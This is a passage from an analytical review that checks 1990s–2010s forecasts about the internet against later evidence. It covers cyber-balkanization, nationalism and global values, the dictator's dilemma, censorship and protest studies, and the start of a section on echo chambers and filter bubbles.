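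Downes credited this change to better communication with "people of like mind and aptitude". This fits poorly with his conclusion, because wars are usually fought between people who are not like-minded. Foreign Policy's *Myths of the Global Information Village* (1997) was more sceptical and dismissed the belief that all humanity was about to share knowledge through a global network.

### How the model works

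Van Alstyne and Brynjolfsson began with the limits of human attention, which the optimists had mostly ignored. In May 1996 the AltaVista search engine had indexed more than 33 million articles and pages. They calculated that reading one month's new listings would take over five years, at one page every ten seconds for eight hours a day. A network can put millions of people within reach, but nobody can pay attention to them all, so some other factor must determine who gets attention once distance no longer does.

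The model has N people and T topics, and each person starts with knowledge of one topic. When someone contacts another person, they add that person's knowledge to their own. A person's knowledge profile, P, lists how much knowledge they can then draw on for each topic. Access, A, is the number of people someone could reach, and the cap, C, is the number of contacts they can handle at once.

To compare two people, i and j, the model treats their profiles as arrows and takes the cosine of the angle between them:

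Sᵢⱼ = (Pᵢ · Pⱼ) / (‖Pᵢ‖ × ‖Pⱼ‖)

The numerator multiplies the two profiles topic by topic and adds up the results. The formula divides this sum by the product of the arrows' lengths, so that only the mix of topics matters and not the total amount of knowledge. Similarity is 1 when two people have the same mix and 0 when they have no topic in common.

A separate measure, the index of balkanized affiliation, covers the whole population. If M(t) is the group of people with access to topic t, the index is:

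β = 1 − [1 / (T(T − 1))] × Σ |M(t) ∩ M(s)|² / (|M(t)| × |M(s)|)

For each pair of different topics, the index squares the number of people who belong to both groups and divides the result by the product of the two groups' sizes. It then subtracts the average over all pairs from 1. The index is 0 if everyone belongs to every group and 1 if no two groups share a member.

In Proposition 1, the optimists' global village follows logically, but only for people with unlimited attention. If people can reach everyone and have no cap on their contacts, they all end up with the same profile, which is everything the society knows. The similarity between any two people is then 1, and the index is 0.

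Proposition 2 adds the cap and a preference for similar people, and the result reverses. Van Alstyne and Brynjolfsson illustrated it with twelve people and three topics. Suppose that four people know topic A, four know B and four know C, and that each person can handle two contacts. At first they can reach only their neighbours, so they form local groups of three. Groups with the make-up ABC, ABC, AAB and BCC reproduce the published figures:

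- A member of an ABC group has the profile (1, 1, 1) and a member of the AAB group has (2, 1, 0). Their similarity is 3/√15, or about 0.77.
- A member of the BCC group has the profile (0, 1, 2) and shares only topic B with the AAB group. Their similarity is 1/5, or 0.2.
- Over all 66 possible pairs of people, including those in the same group, the average similarity is 0.77.
- Nine people have access to A, all twelve to B and nine to C. The overlap terms are 0.75 for A and B, 0.75 for B and C, and 0.44 for A and C. They average 0.65, so the index is 0.35.

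Now everyone gains access to everyone else. The four people who know A connect only with one another, and the other two groups of four do the same. Similarity is 1 within each community and 0 between them. Only 18 of the 66 pairs are in the same community, so average similarity falls to 0.27. The communities share no members, so the index rises to 1, which means the population is completely divided, even though nobody has lost a connection they wanted.

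The general proof depends on how many similar people someone can expect to find. If a fraction f of the population shares a person's interest, and that person can reach A people, about A × f of those people will share it. While that number is below C, the cap on contacts, the person has room for other kinds of contact. Once A reaches C/f, similar people can fill every place. If one person in 10,000 shares an interest and the cap is 20 contacts, someone with that interest would probably know nobody who shares it in a town of 5,000, but a network of 200,000 people would supply all 20. Wider access therefore makes the biggest difference to people with rare interests, such as the *Star Trek* fans and militia members whom Van Alstyne and Brynjolfsson mentioned.

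Raising the cap on contacts does not solve the problem by itself. In the paper's example, giving everyone 50% more contacts left the index at 1, because people used the extra contacts to meet more members of their own community (Proposition 3). Division also does not require a strong preference for similar people (Proposition 4). In another version of the twelve-person example, with global access throughout, the index was 0.49 when people did not care whom they met. It rose to 0.84 when each person reserved one of two contacts for someone similar, and to 1 when they reserved both.

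People can also be shut out against their will. Proposition 5 groups people by level of quality instead of by topic. The people everyone most wants to know fill all their places for contacts with one another, and the next level down then does the same. People in the bottom group may be unable to get varied contacts even if they want them.

### What the forecast depends on

Van Alstyne and Brynjolfsson forecast that more connection would increase division if people's tastes were narrower than the mix of people around them, and reduce it if their tastes were broader. For example, a curious teenager in a village where everyone thinks alike should meet more variety online, while a hobbyist in a mixed city may meet less. They stated that they were not arguing that more connection must bring more division. In the abstract of the later journal version, *Global Village or Cyber-Balkans?* (2005),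 they concluded that preferences, rather than geography or technology, become the main influence on the boundaries of communities.

The propositions are theorems, so later events cannot refute them, but evidence can show whether real people satisfy their conditions. Preferences may also change. Van Alstyne and Brynjolfsson suggested that someone who reads about wine may come to want only fine burgundies, and that filters would speed up this narrowing. They acknowledged in a footnote that people might instead get bored and broaden their interests, but offered no theorem about which would happen.

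The model tracks topics and not opinions, which is a more serious limitation for anyone forecasting belief convergence. Two people who read constantly about immigration have a similarity of 1, even if one wants open borders and the other wants no immigration. Van Alstyne and Brynjolfsson warned that like-minded people who find each other may polarize further, but that claim does not come from the model. Research on polarization of this kind belongs mostly with the echo-chamber forecasts of the 2000s.

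### Did nationalism fade?

Kluver, then at the National University of Singapore, did an early test of Negroponte's forecast using the crisis that began on 1 April 2001, when an American surveillance plane and a Chinese fighter collided. The Chinese pilot died, and the American plane made a forced landing in China. Posts on CNN's online China forum rose from about 20 a day to more than 3,600, including one that recommended bombing China. Hackers from each country attacked hundreds of websites in the other.

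Some people, mostly in China, did use the internet to hear from the other side. Chinese users posted American news stories on a forum run by the People's Daily newspaper, and reposted them under new titles when censors took them down. The optimists had wanted people to learn what foreigners thought without an editor in between, but this direct contact was not always calming. One post on a Chinese site reproduced an American's threatening suggestion to blow up Hainan, the island where the plane had landed.

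Kluver also cited Pew polls in which the share of Americans who saw China as an adversary or a serious problem rose from 61% in March 2000 to 70% after the crisis. The polls are weak evidence about the internet, because a military confrontation would probably have hardened opinion anyway and the polls did not compare people online with people offline. The case does show that an international forum can be lively without producing much goodwill.

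Foreign countries were a click away, as Negroponte had promised, but most people were not looking abroad, and the most popular news sites gave them few reasons to. Curran's openDemocracy essay describes a 2010 study of leading news websites in nine countries, which found that they carried mainly national news and were only slightly more international than the main television bulletins.

By Negroponte's twenty-year deadline in November 2017, Britain had voted to leave the European Union and the United States had elected a president who campaigned on "America First", so children could still learn what nationalism was from the news. In a 2013 talk summarized by Long Now, a foundation that promotes long-term thinking, Negroponte called nationalism "the biggest disease on the planet", which suggests he no longer thought it was disappearing.

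Negroponte's forecast failed, but a much more modest one, that people who grew up online would be less nationalistic than their parents, might have done better. Testing it would require surveys that compare generations and separate the internet's influence from that of education and wealth.

### Did the world's values grow more alike?

The best evidence on Vern Ehlers's forecast of a community of tolerant world citizens is *Worldwide divergence of values* (Jackson and Medvedev, 2024). It uses the World Values Survey, which has measured the values of representative samples of adults since 1981. The data cover 406,185 people in 76 national cultures up to 2022.

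Jackson and Medvedev chose 40 questions that appeared in all seven rounds of the survey. For each question, they put the answers on a common scale, averaged them by country, and measured the spread of the country averages. The spread grew on 27 of the 40 questions, meaning that countries diverged, and it grew most sharply on questions about tolerance and self-expression. Between the first round and the last, it increased by 141% on whether homosexuality is justifiable and by 42% on the importance of obedience in children.

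Some countries moved in opposite directions. The share of Australians who named obedience as an important quality in children fell from 39% to 18%, while in Pakistan it rose from 32% to 49%. Others moved in the same direction at different speeds. On a scale from 0 to 1, acceptance of homosexuality rose from 0.49 to 0.74 in Canada between about 2000 and 2020, and from 0.29 to 0.44 in Hong Kong, so the gap between them grew by half. Ehlers was partly right about tolerance, which rose in Europe, the Americas and Oceania, but he was wrong to expect one worldwide community built on it, since average views on these questions were stable in Asia and Africa.

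The average values of countries near each other became more alike. The link between geographic closeness and similar values roughly doubled, from 0.16 in the first round to 0.35 in the last. Negroponte had instead expected physical space to become irrelevant in digital neighbourhoods, and Van Alstyne and Brynjolfsson had expected shared interests to replace it. Jackson and Medvedev also found no general trend in disagreement within countries, which rose in some and fell in others. It should have risen generally if electronic communities had been replacing national values.

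These findings do not show what effect the internet had, because the study did not measure internet use or compare similar places with and without it. Of the national characteristics tested, only wealth predicted how unusual a country's values were, and that link varied by region. The internet is unlikely to be the main cause of the divergence, because values were already moving apart in the 1980s and 1990s, when few people were online. Among 33 countries with data for the 1990s, 2000s and 2010s, values were further apart in the 2000s than in the 1990s, but the 2010s brought no significant further change. Divergence therefore slowed while internet use was spreading fastest. The internet may have increased or reduced the divergence, but finding out which would take a natural experiment.

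### Did science split into smaller worlds?

Van Alstyne and Brynjolfsson also applied their argument to researchers in a short companion article in Science, *Could the Internet Balkanize Science?* (1996). They pointed out that some discoveries depend on contact between fields. Fischer Black and Myron Scholes, for example, recognized their formula for pricing stock options as a physics equation for heat transfer. A physicist who talks to an economist gives up time, but much of the benefit goes to other people, so researchers who consider only their own benefit will have too few such conversations.

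Van Alstyne and Brynjolfsson had thin evidence that this was already happening. They cited figures for four leading economics journals, in which long-distance co-authorships rose from 4.6% in the 1960s to 27.6% in the 1990s. The figures show that economists worked more with distant colleagues, but not that they stopped talking to people in other fields. Most of the period also came before the web.

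The sociologist James Evans ran a larger test in *Electronic Publication and the Narrowing of Science and Scholarship* (2008). He combined a database of 34 million articles with records of when journals became available online. As more issues came online, researchers cited newer articles and concentrated their citations on fewer articles and journals. Evans suggested that browsing printed volumes had led researchers to work they were not looking for, while searching and following links took them quickly to work their colleagues already favoured.

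Vincent Larivière, Yves Gingras and Éric Archambault disputed Evans's conclusion in *The Decline in the Concentration of Citations, 1900–2007* (2009). They measured what share of papers received any citations, how few papers accounted for most citations, and how citations scored on a standard index of concentration. On all three measures, citations had become more widely spread.

The two results conflict less than they appear to. Larivière and colleagues described the overall trend, while Evans estimated what changed as journals went online. Online access could have pushed researchers towards the same few papers while something stronger, such as longer reference lists, spread citations out. The overall trend rules out a general narrowing of citations, but not a narrowing effect from online access.

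Neither study quite tests the model. Evans worried that scientists would reach consensus too fast, with everyone citing the same papers, while Van Alstyne and Brynjolfsson worried that groups would no longer share anything. If biologists and physicists all cited the same ten papers, citations would be extremely concentrated, but the index of balkanized affiliation would be low. A proper test would track how often researchers in one field cite or work with those in another, and compare fields that went online earlier with those that went online later.

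### Verdicts

| Forecast | Trend | Cause |
|---|---|---|
| Children who do not know what nationalism is, by about 2017 (Negroponte) | Failed | Unsupported |
| World peace through the breaking down of borders (Negroponte) | Failed | Unsupported |
| More tolerant people around the world (Ehlers) | Partly borne out | Unsupported |
| A single world community with shared values (Ehlers) | Failed | Unsupported |
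| National values giving way to those of electronic communities (Negroponte) | Unresolved, with indirect evidence against it | Unsupported |
| Wider access dividing people whose tastes are narrow, as applied to science (Van Alstyne and Brynjolfsson) | Unresolved | Contested |

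## 1997 to 2012: forecasts that the internet would weaken dictatorships

Nicholas Negroponte expected the internet to make nations less hostile to one another. Other forecasters, many of them American politicians, expected it to weaken dictators. They argued that a ruler must either let computer networks in and lose control of information or keep them out and lose economic growth, and that either choice weakens the regime. This argument became known as the dictator's dilemma. Political scientists also use the phrase for the older problem that a ruler whom everyone fears cannot find out what people think.

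### How the forecast developed

George Shultz, then US secretary of state, made the argument in Paris in early 1986, in a speech titled *The Shape, Scope, and Consequences of the Age of Information*. He said that closed regimes faced "an agonizing choice" between allowing the freedoms that technical progress requires and falling further behind the West. Most of them kept their photocopiers locked up, and he doubted that such countries would produce good information technology. He named China as a test case. But he claimed only that the technology offered people in unfree countries "a glimmer of hope".

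Ronald Reagan made a bolder forecast in London in June 1989, shortly after the Chinese army crushed the protests in Tiananmen Square. The former president predicted that "the David of the microchip" would bring down "the Goliath of totalitarianism". According to the Los Angeles Times' *Tide of Democracy Sweeping Over China, East Europe, Reagan Says*, he thought people in totalitarian countries might wait "years or even decades" for democracy. He set no firmer deadline, so the survival of some dictatorships doesn't prove his forecast wrong.

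Christopher Kedzie, a doctoral fellow at the RAND Graduate School, tried to test the idea with statistics in his 1997 dissertation, *Communication and Democracy*, whose subtitle mentions the dictator's dilemma. A blog post, *The Emergent Dictator's Dilemma* (2001), quotes the dissertation's opening claim that a strong correlation between networks and democracy seemed to offer "new policy options for promoting democracy worldwide".

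Kedzie's *Democracy and Network Interconnectivity* (1995), a forerunner of the dissertation, shows the method. Kedzie counted the connection points per person in 140 countries on each of four email networks, including the internet. A country scored 0 for a network it lacked and 1 to 4 for one it had, so totals ranged from 0 to 16. He compared the totals with Freedom House's ratings of political rights and civil liberties. Each extra point was associated with a democracy rating about 5% higher. Networks predicted democracy better than income, schooling, life expectancy or ethnic make-up did, and the link was strongest in Africa and the former communist bloc.

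Kedzie knew that democracies might adopt email sooner, so he used literacy and telephone lines to predict how connected each country would be, then checked whether the predicted connectivity went with democracy. It did, while democracy did not predict connectivity. But the technique only works if literacy and telephones affect democracy through email alone, which is hard to believe, since people who can read and telephone one another can organise without a computer. Connectivity and income were also so closely correlated (0.84) that their effects were hard to separate. Some of his models implied that richer countries were less democratic, other things being equal. Kedzie noted that some scholars thought democracy had an economic cost, but the correlation between connectivity and income could also produce such a result.

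Kedzie's data also covered only 1993 and 1994, so they could not show whether democracy or internet connection came first. Poland, for example, voted its communists out in 1989 and connected to the internet in 1991. He admitted that it might be premature to infer a cause, but still concluded that governments suppressing the new technologies did so "at the peril of economic growth".

In March 2000, Bill Clinton used the dilemma to argue that Congress should give China permanent normal trading status as it joined the World Trade Organization. In *Remarks at the Paul H. Nitze School of Advanced International Studies* (2000), he said that China's leaders could open their markets and risk unrest and demands for freedom, or stay closed and lose the investment they needed. He forecast that liberty would spread "by cell phone and cable modem", and compared China's attempts to crack down on the internet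 to nailing Jell-O to the wall. He said that economic innovation and political empowerment would "inevitably go hand in hand".

Clinton hedged more than his famous joke suggests. In the same speech he said that trade did not guarantee political reform and would only force China to face the choice sooner. A week earlier, according to *President Clinton March 1 Remarks on China WTO/NTR Debate* (2000), he had said that nobody knew what China would be like in 20 years. He also repeated a forecast that China would have more than 20 million internet addresses by the end of 2000. Internet use was much easier to predict than how society would change, and RAND later put the number of Chinese users that year at 22.5 million.

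Larry Diamond, a Stanford political scientist, gave this optimism its best-known label in *Liberation Technology* (2010). He argued that the internet and mobile phones let citizens express opinions, mobilise protests and "expand the horizons of freedom". But he warned that autocrats were learning to master the same tools, and expected political organisation and strategy to matter as well as technology. The activist Wael Ghonim, whose Facebook page helped to start the Egyptian uprising of January 2011, told CNN in February 2011 that to liberate a society you just had to give it the internet. He said in a later TED talk that he had been wrong.

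### What RAND told American intelligence

*The Global Course of the Information Revolution* (Hundley, Anderson and colleagues, 2003) is a RAND study commissioned by the National Intelligence Council, which prepares long-range assessments for the US government. It looked roughly 5 to 15 years ahead and was based mainly on the judgment of experts at a series of conferences.

The study correctly predicted that China would become a major producer of information technology, but its political forecast was wrong. It assumed that the government would go on liberalising gradually, and said that information technology "should further this liberalization" from below by helping activists and from above through online government services. A note in the study, however, pointed to a less hopeful view of China's prospects.

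Hundley and colleagues were more careful about the other Asian countries. They reported that information technology had visibly influenced politics in China, Indonesia, Malaysia, the Philippines and South Korea, but not in Singapore, Myanmar, Australia, India or Japan. Heavy internet restrictions did not reliably distinguish the two groups, and the researchers attributed the differences to local circumstances.

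For the Middle East and North Africa, the study sorted governments by how they handled the internet. "Fearful" governments, such as those of Libya and Syria, severely limited or banned it. Tunisia, Saudi Arabia and others wanted the "best of both", meaning commercial benefits with tight control. "Driven" countries, including Egypt, Bahrain and Yemen, wanted the benefits enough to accept some risk. Between December 2010 and the end of 2011, mass uprisings broke out in all the countries named here except Saudi Arabia, so a government's internet policy was a poor predictor of whether its people would revolt.

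The study did not foresee those uprisings. It expected Tunisia to carry on "slowly and unspectacularly", although this referred to the country's progress with technology, not the stability of its government. Two of its general points have held up well. It said that the new technology would help disaffected people to unite and organise. It also noted that rulers in the region had used earlier inventions for their own purposes, tapping telephones and broadcasting propaganda on radio and television, and that every government there was trying to do the same with the internet.

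### The sceptics

In *Open Networks, Closed Regimes* (2003), Kalathil and Boas studied China, Cuba, Singapore, Vietnam, Burma, the United Arab Emirates, Saudi Arabia and Egypt to test the assumption that the internet threatens authoritarian rule. They concluded that it does not necessarily do so. These governments were shaping the network as they built it, and some used it to deliver services that made them more popular. *New Carnegie Book Shatters Conventional Wisdom About Impact of the Internet* (Carnegie Endowment, 2003) presented the book as a reply to Reagan. Steven Clift, who ran the Democracies Online network, forwarded the book's announcement with his own warning about "a growing list of authoritarian states" that would use technology to keep power.

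In *Small Change*, published in The New Yorker in October 2010, Malcolm Gladwell objected that dangerous protest depends on close friendships. He cited the sociologist Doug McAdam's research on people who volunteered to register black voters in Mississippi in 1964. Those who went were more likely than those who dropped out to have close friends who were going. Gladwell thought social media connect people who barely know each other, and that such people will make only small sacrifices for a cause. For example, the Save Darfur Coalition's Facebook page had 1,282,339 members, who had given an average of nine cents each. He added that online networks cannot plan a long campaign against an organised opponent because they have no leaders or chain of command.

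In *The Net Delusion*, published in January 2011 during the Tunisian uprising, the Belarusian writer Evgeny Morozov argued that the internet would improve dictators' old tools of censorship, surveillance and propaganda. He also thought that most people would use it for entertainment and become less political. His precedent was East Germany. Holger Kern and Jens Hainmueller had found, in *Opium for the Masses* (2009), that East Germans who could receive West German television were more content with the communist regime than those who could not. Morozov also contributed to *Liberation Technology*, a 2012 collection that Diamond and Plattner edited.

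Several of these claims are specific enough to test. Gladwell's argument implies that social media should not increase risky protest, and that movements organised online should win less often. Morozov's implies that people with open access will mostly ignore political news and that governments will use the network to find their opponents. Kalathil and Boas made a weaker claim, because "not necessarily a threat" would be true if even a few regimes survived. It was still useful because it contradicted Clinton's "inevitably". Morozov's larger suggestion that the internet could leave the world less free overall is harder to test, because he did not say how much less or by when.

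### Did people want uncensored news?

For the internet to bring down a dictator, people must want forbidden information and be able to get it, the information must turn them against the government, they must act together, and the government must then give way. Researchers have since tested each of these steps.

The optimists assumed that people living under dictatorships would want censored political information. A programmer who helped dissidents get round censorship already doubted this in the early 2000s. He complains in *World wide wash*, Thompson's review of *Open Networks, Closed Regimes*, that Chinese users cared more about evading the filters on pornography than those on politics.

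An experiment that directly tested demand for uncensored information fits Morozov's view better than Clinton's. For *The Impact of Media Censorship* (2019), Yuyu Chen and David Yang recruited about 1,800 university students in Beijing and gave a random group of them 18 months of free access to software that bypassed Chinese censorship. Nearly half of those offered the software never used it, and almost none of those who did spent time on the foreign news sites it unblocked.

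But Chen and Yang also paid some of the students for four months to answer quizzes about stories in the foreign press. These students kept reading it after the payments stopped. They learned more about censored events, trusted the Chinese government less and became more pessimistic about the economy. The students had therefore shown little interest before partly because they did not know what the foreign press offered. Very little of what they learned spread to their roommates, so a small informed group would not quickly inform everyone else. The experiment covered students at elite universities, who may have had more to lose from a change of regime than other young people.

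Blocking a service that people already use can lead them to evade censorship. When China blocked Instagram in September 2014, many users obtained software to get around the block. William Hobbs and Margaret Roberts found, in *How Sudden Censorship Can Increase Access to Information* (2018), that these people then joined Twitter and Facebook and read Wikipedia pages that the censors had long blocked. A government is less likely to cause this if it blocks a service before people get used to it.

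### What the censors removed

Clinton's Jell-O remark assumed that a censor has to stop everything. In *How Censorship in China Allows Government Criticism but Silences Collective Expression* (2013), Gary King, Jennifer Pan and Margaret Roberts showed how China managed by removing only some posts. They collected millions of posts from nearly 1,400 Chinese social media services before the censors reached them, and later found that about 13% had been deleted. Posts about events that could bring crowds onto the streets were especially likely to be removed, even when they supported the government, while posts that attacked the government or its leaders were not.

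King and colleagues confirmed the pattern in an experiment published in 2014, in which they opened accounts on 100 Chinese sites and submitted posts with randomly assigned content. In a 2017 study, they estimated that people working for the government also wrote about 448 million posts a year. Most of these posts praised the country or changed the subject, and few argued with critics.

Officials can read any criticism that censors leave online, which reduces the dictator's older dilemma of not knowing what people think. But Dimitar Gueorguiev and Edmund Malesky re-examined the 2013 data and argued that some of the surviving criticism came from public consultations, where the government had asked for comments. When they excluded those posts, criticism did raise the risk of deletion. Censorship also tightened after Xi Jinping became leader in 2012.

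China therefore took neither of the dilemma's two options. By the end of 2024 it had about 1.1 billion people online, and its economy was more than ten times larger in dollar terms than when Clinton spoke. North Korea refused the open internet and stayed poor, as the dilemma implies, but it was already poor, and its regime also survived.

### Did the internet reduce trust in governments?

The largest study of this question supports the optimists, but only where the internet is uncensored. *3G Internet and Confidence in Government* (2021), by Sergei Guriev, Nikita Melnikov and Ekaterina Zhuravskaya, combined maps of fast mobile internet coverage with Gallup surveys of 840,537 people in 2,232 regions of 116 countries between 2008 and 2017. It compared changes in opinion in regions that gained coverage with those in regions of the same country that did not. Going from no coverage to full coverage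 lowered the share of people with confidence in their government by about 6 percentage points. Better coverage also made people more aware of real corruption scandals, such as those in the Panama Papers.

The effect was strongest where the government censored the press and television but left the internet alone, and it disappeared where the government censored the internet. The dilemma therefore has some force against a ruler who controls only the old media. It has much less force against the rulers with the most to hide, because they have the strongest reason to censor the internet as well.

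The same study also gives reason to doubt the forecast that the internet would favour democracy. In Europe, 3G coverage reduced the vote for governing parties, and populists gained rather than the established opposition. Uncensored internet access seems to hurt whoever is in office, and only democracies are sure to allow it.

A government can survive some loss of trust if it manages public opinion. *How Modern Dictators Survive* (Guriev and Treisman, 2015) models a ruler who stays in power by convincing the public that he is competent. He can spend money on propaganda, censorship, favours for the well-informed elite, or police. Citizens judge him by their living standards as well as by what they read. The most threatening news for him is evidence that he governs badly, so a long period of growth protects him even if some criticism gets through.

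### Did phones and social media increase protest?

The optimists did much better here. In *Liberation Technology: Mobile Phones and Political Mobilization in Africa* (2020), Marco Manacorda and Andrea Tesei studied the whole of Africa from 1998 to 2012. They divided the continent into squares about 55 kilometres across and matched phone coverage with records of protests. Companies may build masts first in busy places, where protests are more likely anyway. To account for this, Manacorda and Tesei used data on lightning, which damages equipment and slows construction where it is frequent but has no obvious connection with politics.

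In normal times, coverage made little difference to protest. In economic downturns, areas with coverage saw more protest than areas without it, by very roughly 10 to 20% when growth fell by about 4 percentage points. Phones made people more responsive to bad economic news and to whether others were protesting. This is close to what Agre's amplification model predicts, since the phones strengthened discontent that already existed. But most of these phones could only make calls and send texts, so the study is better evidence about mobile networks than about the internet.

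*Social Media and Protest Participation* (2020), by Ruben Enikolopov, Alexey Makarin and Maria Petrova, provides stronger evidence on social media from the protests that followed Russia's disputed parliamentary election of December 2011. The founder of VK, Russia's largest social network, recruited its first users from among his fellow students in St Petersburg. Cities that happened to send more students to his university while he was there therefore took up VK earlier than cities that sent more students a few years before or after. A 10% increase in VK use raised the chance of a protest in a city by 4.6% and the number of protesters by 19%.

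Surprisingly, support for the government was slightly higher in cities with more VK users. VK seems to have helped existing opponents find one another and agree on a time and place to protest. The spread of forbidden information, on which Shultz and Clinton based their forecasts, may therefore matter less than coordination.

Even heavy censorship has not prevented this effect. In *Social Media and Collective Action in China* (2024), Bei Qin, David Strömberg and Yanhui Wu analysed 13.2 billion Chinese microblog posts. They found that protests and strikes spread from city to city along social media connections, although hardly any posts explicitly helped to organise them. But most of these protests were about wages, land or pollution, and did not seek to overthrow the government.

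These results contradict Gladwell's claim that online networks cannot produce risky protest. People may still have gone to the demonstrations with close friends after learning about them online, which would fit his reasoning, and none of the three studies can rule that out.

### Did regimes fall?

The results for regimes are much weaker. In *Empowering Activists or Autocrats?* (2015), Espen Geelmuyden Rød and Nils Weidmann compared dictatorships from the early 1990s to 2010 to see which ones expanded the internet and whether those moved towards democracy. Regimes that tried hardest to suppress independent public debate were more likely to introduce the internet, which is the opposite of what the dilemma implies. More internet access had no detectable effect on political institutions.

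Rød and Weidmann called this moderate support for the view that the internet is a tool of repression. Few dictatorships become democracies in any given year, so their method could miss a small effect, and their data stop just before the Arab uprisings. The uprisings do not change this conclusion much, because rulers fell in Tunisia, Egypt, Libya and Yemen, but only Tunisia became a democracy, and its president suspended parliament in 2021. Egypt's army took power in 2013, Bahrain's government crushed the protests there, and civil wars followed in Libya, Syria and Yemen.

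Events in Egypt also suggest that a government can't simply end protests by shutting down the internet. Hosni Mubarak's government cut almost all internet and mobile service on 28 January 2011, and the protests grew. Navid Hassanpour later argued that the blackout spread the protests across Cairo because people had to go outside to find out what was happening. Bangladesh's government also shut down the internet during student protests in July 2024, and it fell within weeks.

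Other governments learned to use the internet against their opponents, as Morozov had expected. Anita Gohdes studied tens of thousands of killings by the Syrian government in *Repression Technology* (2020). Where internet access was good, a larger share of the victims appeared to be people the government had singled out. Where the government had cut access, its violence was more indiscriminate. This suggests that leaving the internet on helped the security services identify people.

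Erica Chenoweth, who keeps a database of mass movements going back to 1900, reported in *The Future of Nonviolent Resistance* (2020) that about 65% of nonviolent campaigns to remove a government or win independence succeeded in the 1990s. After 2010 fewer than 34% did, although there were more campaigns than ever. Chenoweth attributed the decline partly to smarter repression and partly to movements that could assemble a crowd online before they had built an organisation. The second reason is close to Gladwell's point about leaders and planning, but the figures alone cannot show which reason matters more.

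Edmond's *Information Revolutions and the Overthrow of Autocratic Regimes* (2003) reaches a similarly discouraging theoretical result. In its model, citizens overthrow the regime if enough of them act, but they are unsure how hard that will be, and the regime can pay for propaganda that makes it look harder. Even rational citizens who know this may misjudge how much the regime is exaggerating. Once the quality of information is high enough, the regime becomes more likely to survive. A model cannot show that this happens in practice, but it refutes the assumption that better information must favour the rebels.

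Most transitions to democracy may also depend on rulers' mistakes, which no forecast about technology includes. *Democracy by Mistake* (2020) found that in more than two-thirds of democratisations since 1800, rulers trying to keep power made mistakes that weakened their hold on it. If so, networks might sometimes help people exploit a ruler's mistake, but how often dictators fall would still depend largely on how often they make such mistakes.

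### What the world trend can show

The world has become less democratic since these forecasts. In its March 2025 report, the V-Dem Institute counted 91 autocracies and 88 democracies in 2024, the first time in over 20 years that autocracies were in the majority. It estimated that 72% of the world's people lived under autocratic rule and that the level of democracy for the average person had fallen back to that of 1985. Freedom House calculated that freedom declined worldwide in 2024 for the nineteenth year in a row.

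Such figures refute a forecast that democracy would spread as the internet did, but they cannot show whether the internet slowed or worsened democracy's decline. The internet reached nearly every country within about 20 years, which left no comparable group of countries without it. Those years also brought a financial crisis, several wars and the rise of a rich authoritarian China.

The headline percentage also combines people in long-standing dictatorships with people in democracies that recently became autocracies. Much of the recent decline happened in countries that were democracies, where elected leaders weakened the courts and the press. V-Dem's reclassification of India as an autocracy moved about 18% of the world's people from the democratic total to the autocratic one. These changes do not show whether the internet weakened dictators who were already in power. Comparisons between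 dictatorships, such as Rød and Weidmann's, are more informative on that question, despite their limits.

### Verdicts

The internet and mobile phones have helped people protest against authoritarian governments, especially when they already had a grievance. But there is no good evidence that this has made dictatorships more likely to become democracies.

| Forecast | Trend | Cause |
|---|---|---|
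| **Protest** | | |
| Networks helping citizens to mobilise (Diamond; Hundley and colleagues) | Borne out | Supported |
| Social media failing to produce risky protest (Gladwell) | Failed | Unsupported |
| Movements organised online struggling to win (Gladwell) | Partly borne out | Contested |
| **Regime change** | | |
| Technology bringing down totalitarian rule (Reagan) | Unresolved, because he set no firm date | Unsupported |
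| Closed regimes having to choose between control and growth (Shultz, Kedzie) | Failed in China | Unsupported |
| China unable to control the internet (Clinton) | Failed | Unsupported |
| Information technology furthering China's liberalisation (Hundley and colleagues) | Failed | Unsupported |
| The internet not necessarily threatening authoritarian rule (Kalathil and Boas) | Borne out | Supported |
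| Dictators using the internet for censorship, surveillance and propaganda (Morozov) | Borne out | Supported |
| The internet leaving the world less free overall (Morozov) | Borne out as a trend | Contested |

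## 2001 to 2011: forecasts of echo chambers, filter bubbles and polarization

Forecasts that the internet would weaken dictators assumed that people with free access to information would read things their rulers disliked. Two American writers worried instead about democracies, where most people already had that access. Cass Sunstein, then a law professor at the University of Chicago, warned in *Republic.com* (2001) that people would use the internet to avoid opinions they disliked. Eli Pariser, a former head of the campaign group MoveOn, warned in *The Filter Bubble* (2011) that software would filter out those opinions without users' consent.

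### Sunstein's echo chambers

Sunstein took up Nicholas Negroponte's idea of a personal electronic newspaper, the "Daily Me", which Negroponte had welcomed. In University of Chicago Law School's *Sunstein on the Internet and Political Polarization*, Sunstein says that for many people the prediction is coming true. His argument has four steps:

1. People who can choose any source mostly choose sources they agree with.
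2. They then have fewer experiences in common and fewer chance encounters with unfamiliar topics and opinions.
3. Like-minded people who mostly hear from one another become more extreme.
4. Citizens who are more extreme and share less govern themselves badly.

The first step resembles the Van Alstyne and Brynjolfsson model, with opinions in place of topics. Sunstein based the move to extremes on group polarization, an older finding from psychology. When most members of a group lean one way, most of the arguments they hear favour that side, and agreement makes each of them more confident. In Nieman Reports' *Enclave Extremism and Journalism's Brave New World*, he called the result "enclave extremism" and said researchers had found group polarization in more than a dozen nations.

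He later said that he had described only what could happen, and he conceded in an afterword to the paperback that the internet was on balance good for democracy. But in the 2001 text he made a firmer claim, a forecast that later evidence can test. *Ideological Segregation Online and Offline* (Gentzkow and Shapiro, 2010) quotes him as writing that the communications market "is rapidly moving" towards a world where liberals read mostly or only liberals and conservatives read mostly or only conservatives.

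### Pariser's filter bubbles

In December 2009, Google began to personalize search results for everyone, including people who had not logged in. Pariser asked two friends to search for "BP" during the company's oil spill in 2010. One got news of the spill and the other got information for investors. He also noticed that posts by his conservative friends, which he wanted to see, had disappeared from his Facebook feed, apparently because he clicked more often on links from liberals.

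He described a loop in which software records what a person clicks, shows more of the same, and treats the next clicks as confirmation. The person never decided to narrow their reading and cannot see what the software left out.

Sunstein and Pariser both expected polarization, so a rise in polarization cannot show which of them was right. Their forecasts differ on what narrows the range of views people see. If people's own choices narrow it, as Sunstein expected, the narrowing should appear even when they go straight to a news site, and changing the software should make little difference. If software narrows it, as Pariser expected, search results and feeds should be narrower than what people would pick for themselves, even for curious people, and switching off personalization should broaden what they see.

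### Did people read only their own side?

Critics doubted Sunstein's forecast from the start, and experts asked about the same idea in 2004 were divided. The sociologist Ronald Jacobs replied to Sunstein in Boston Review that the most popular sites in March 2001 were Yahoo, AOL and MSN, each of which reached more than 45% of the internet audience. These sites carried a general mix of stories, much as a newspaper does. Jacobs was right about typical users, but part of his argument no longer holds, because it relied on the average user spending only about ten hours a month online, which left plenty of time to encounter other views elsewhere.

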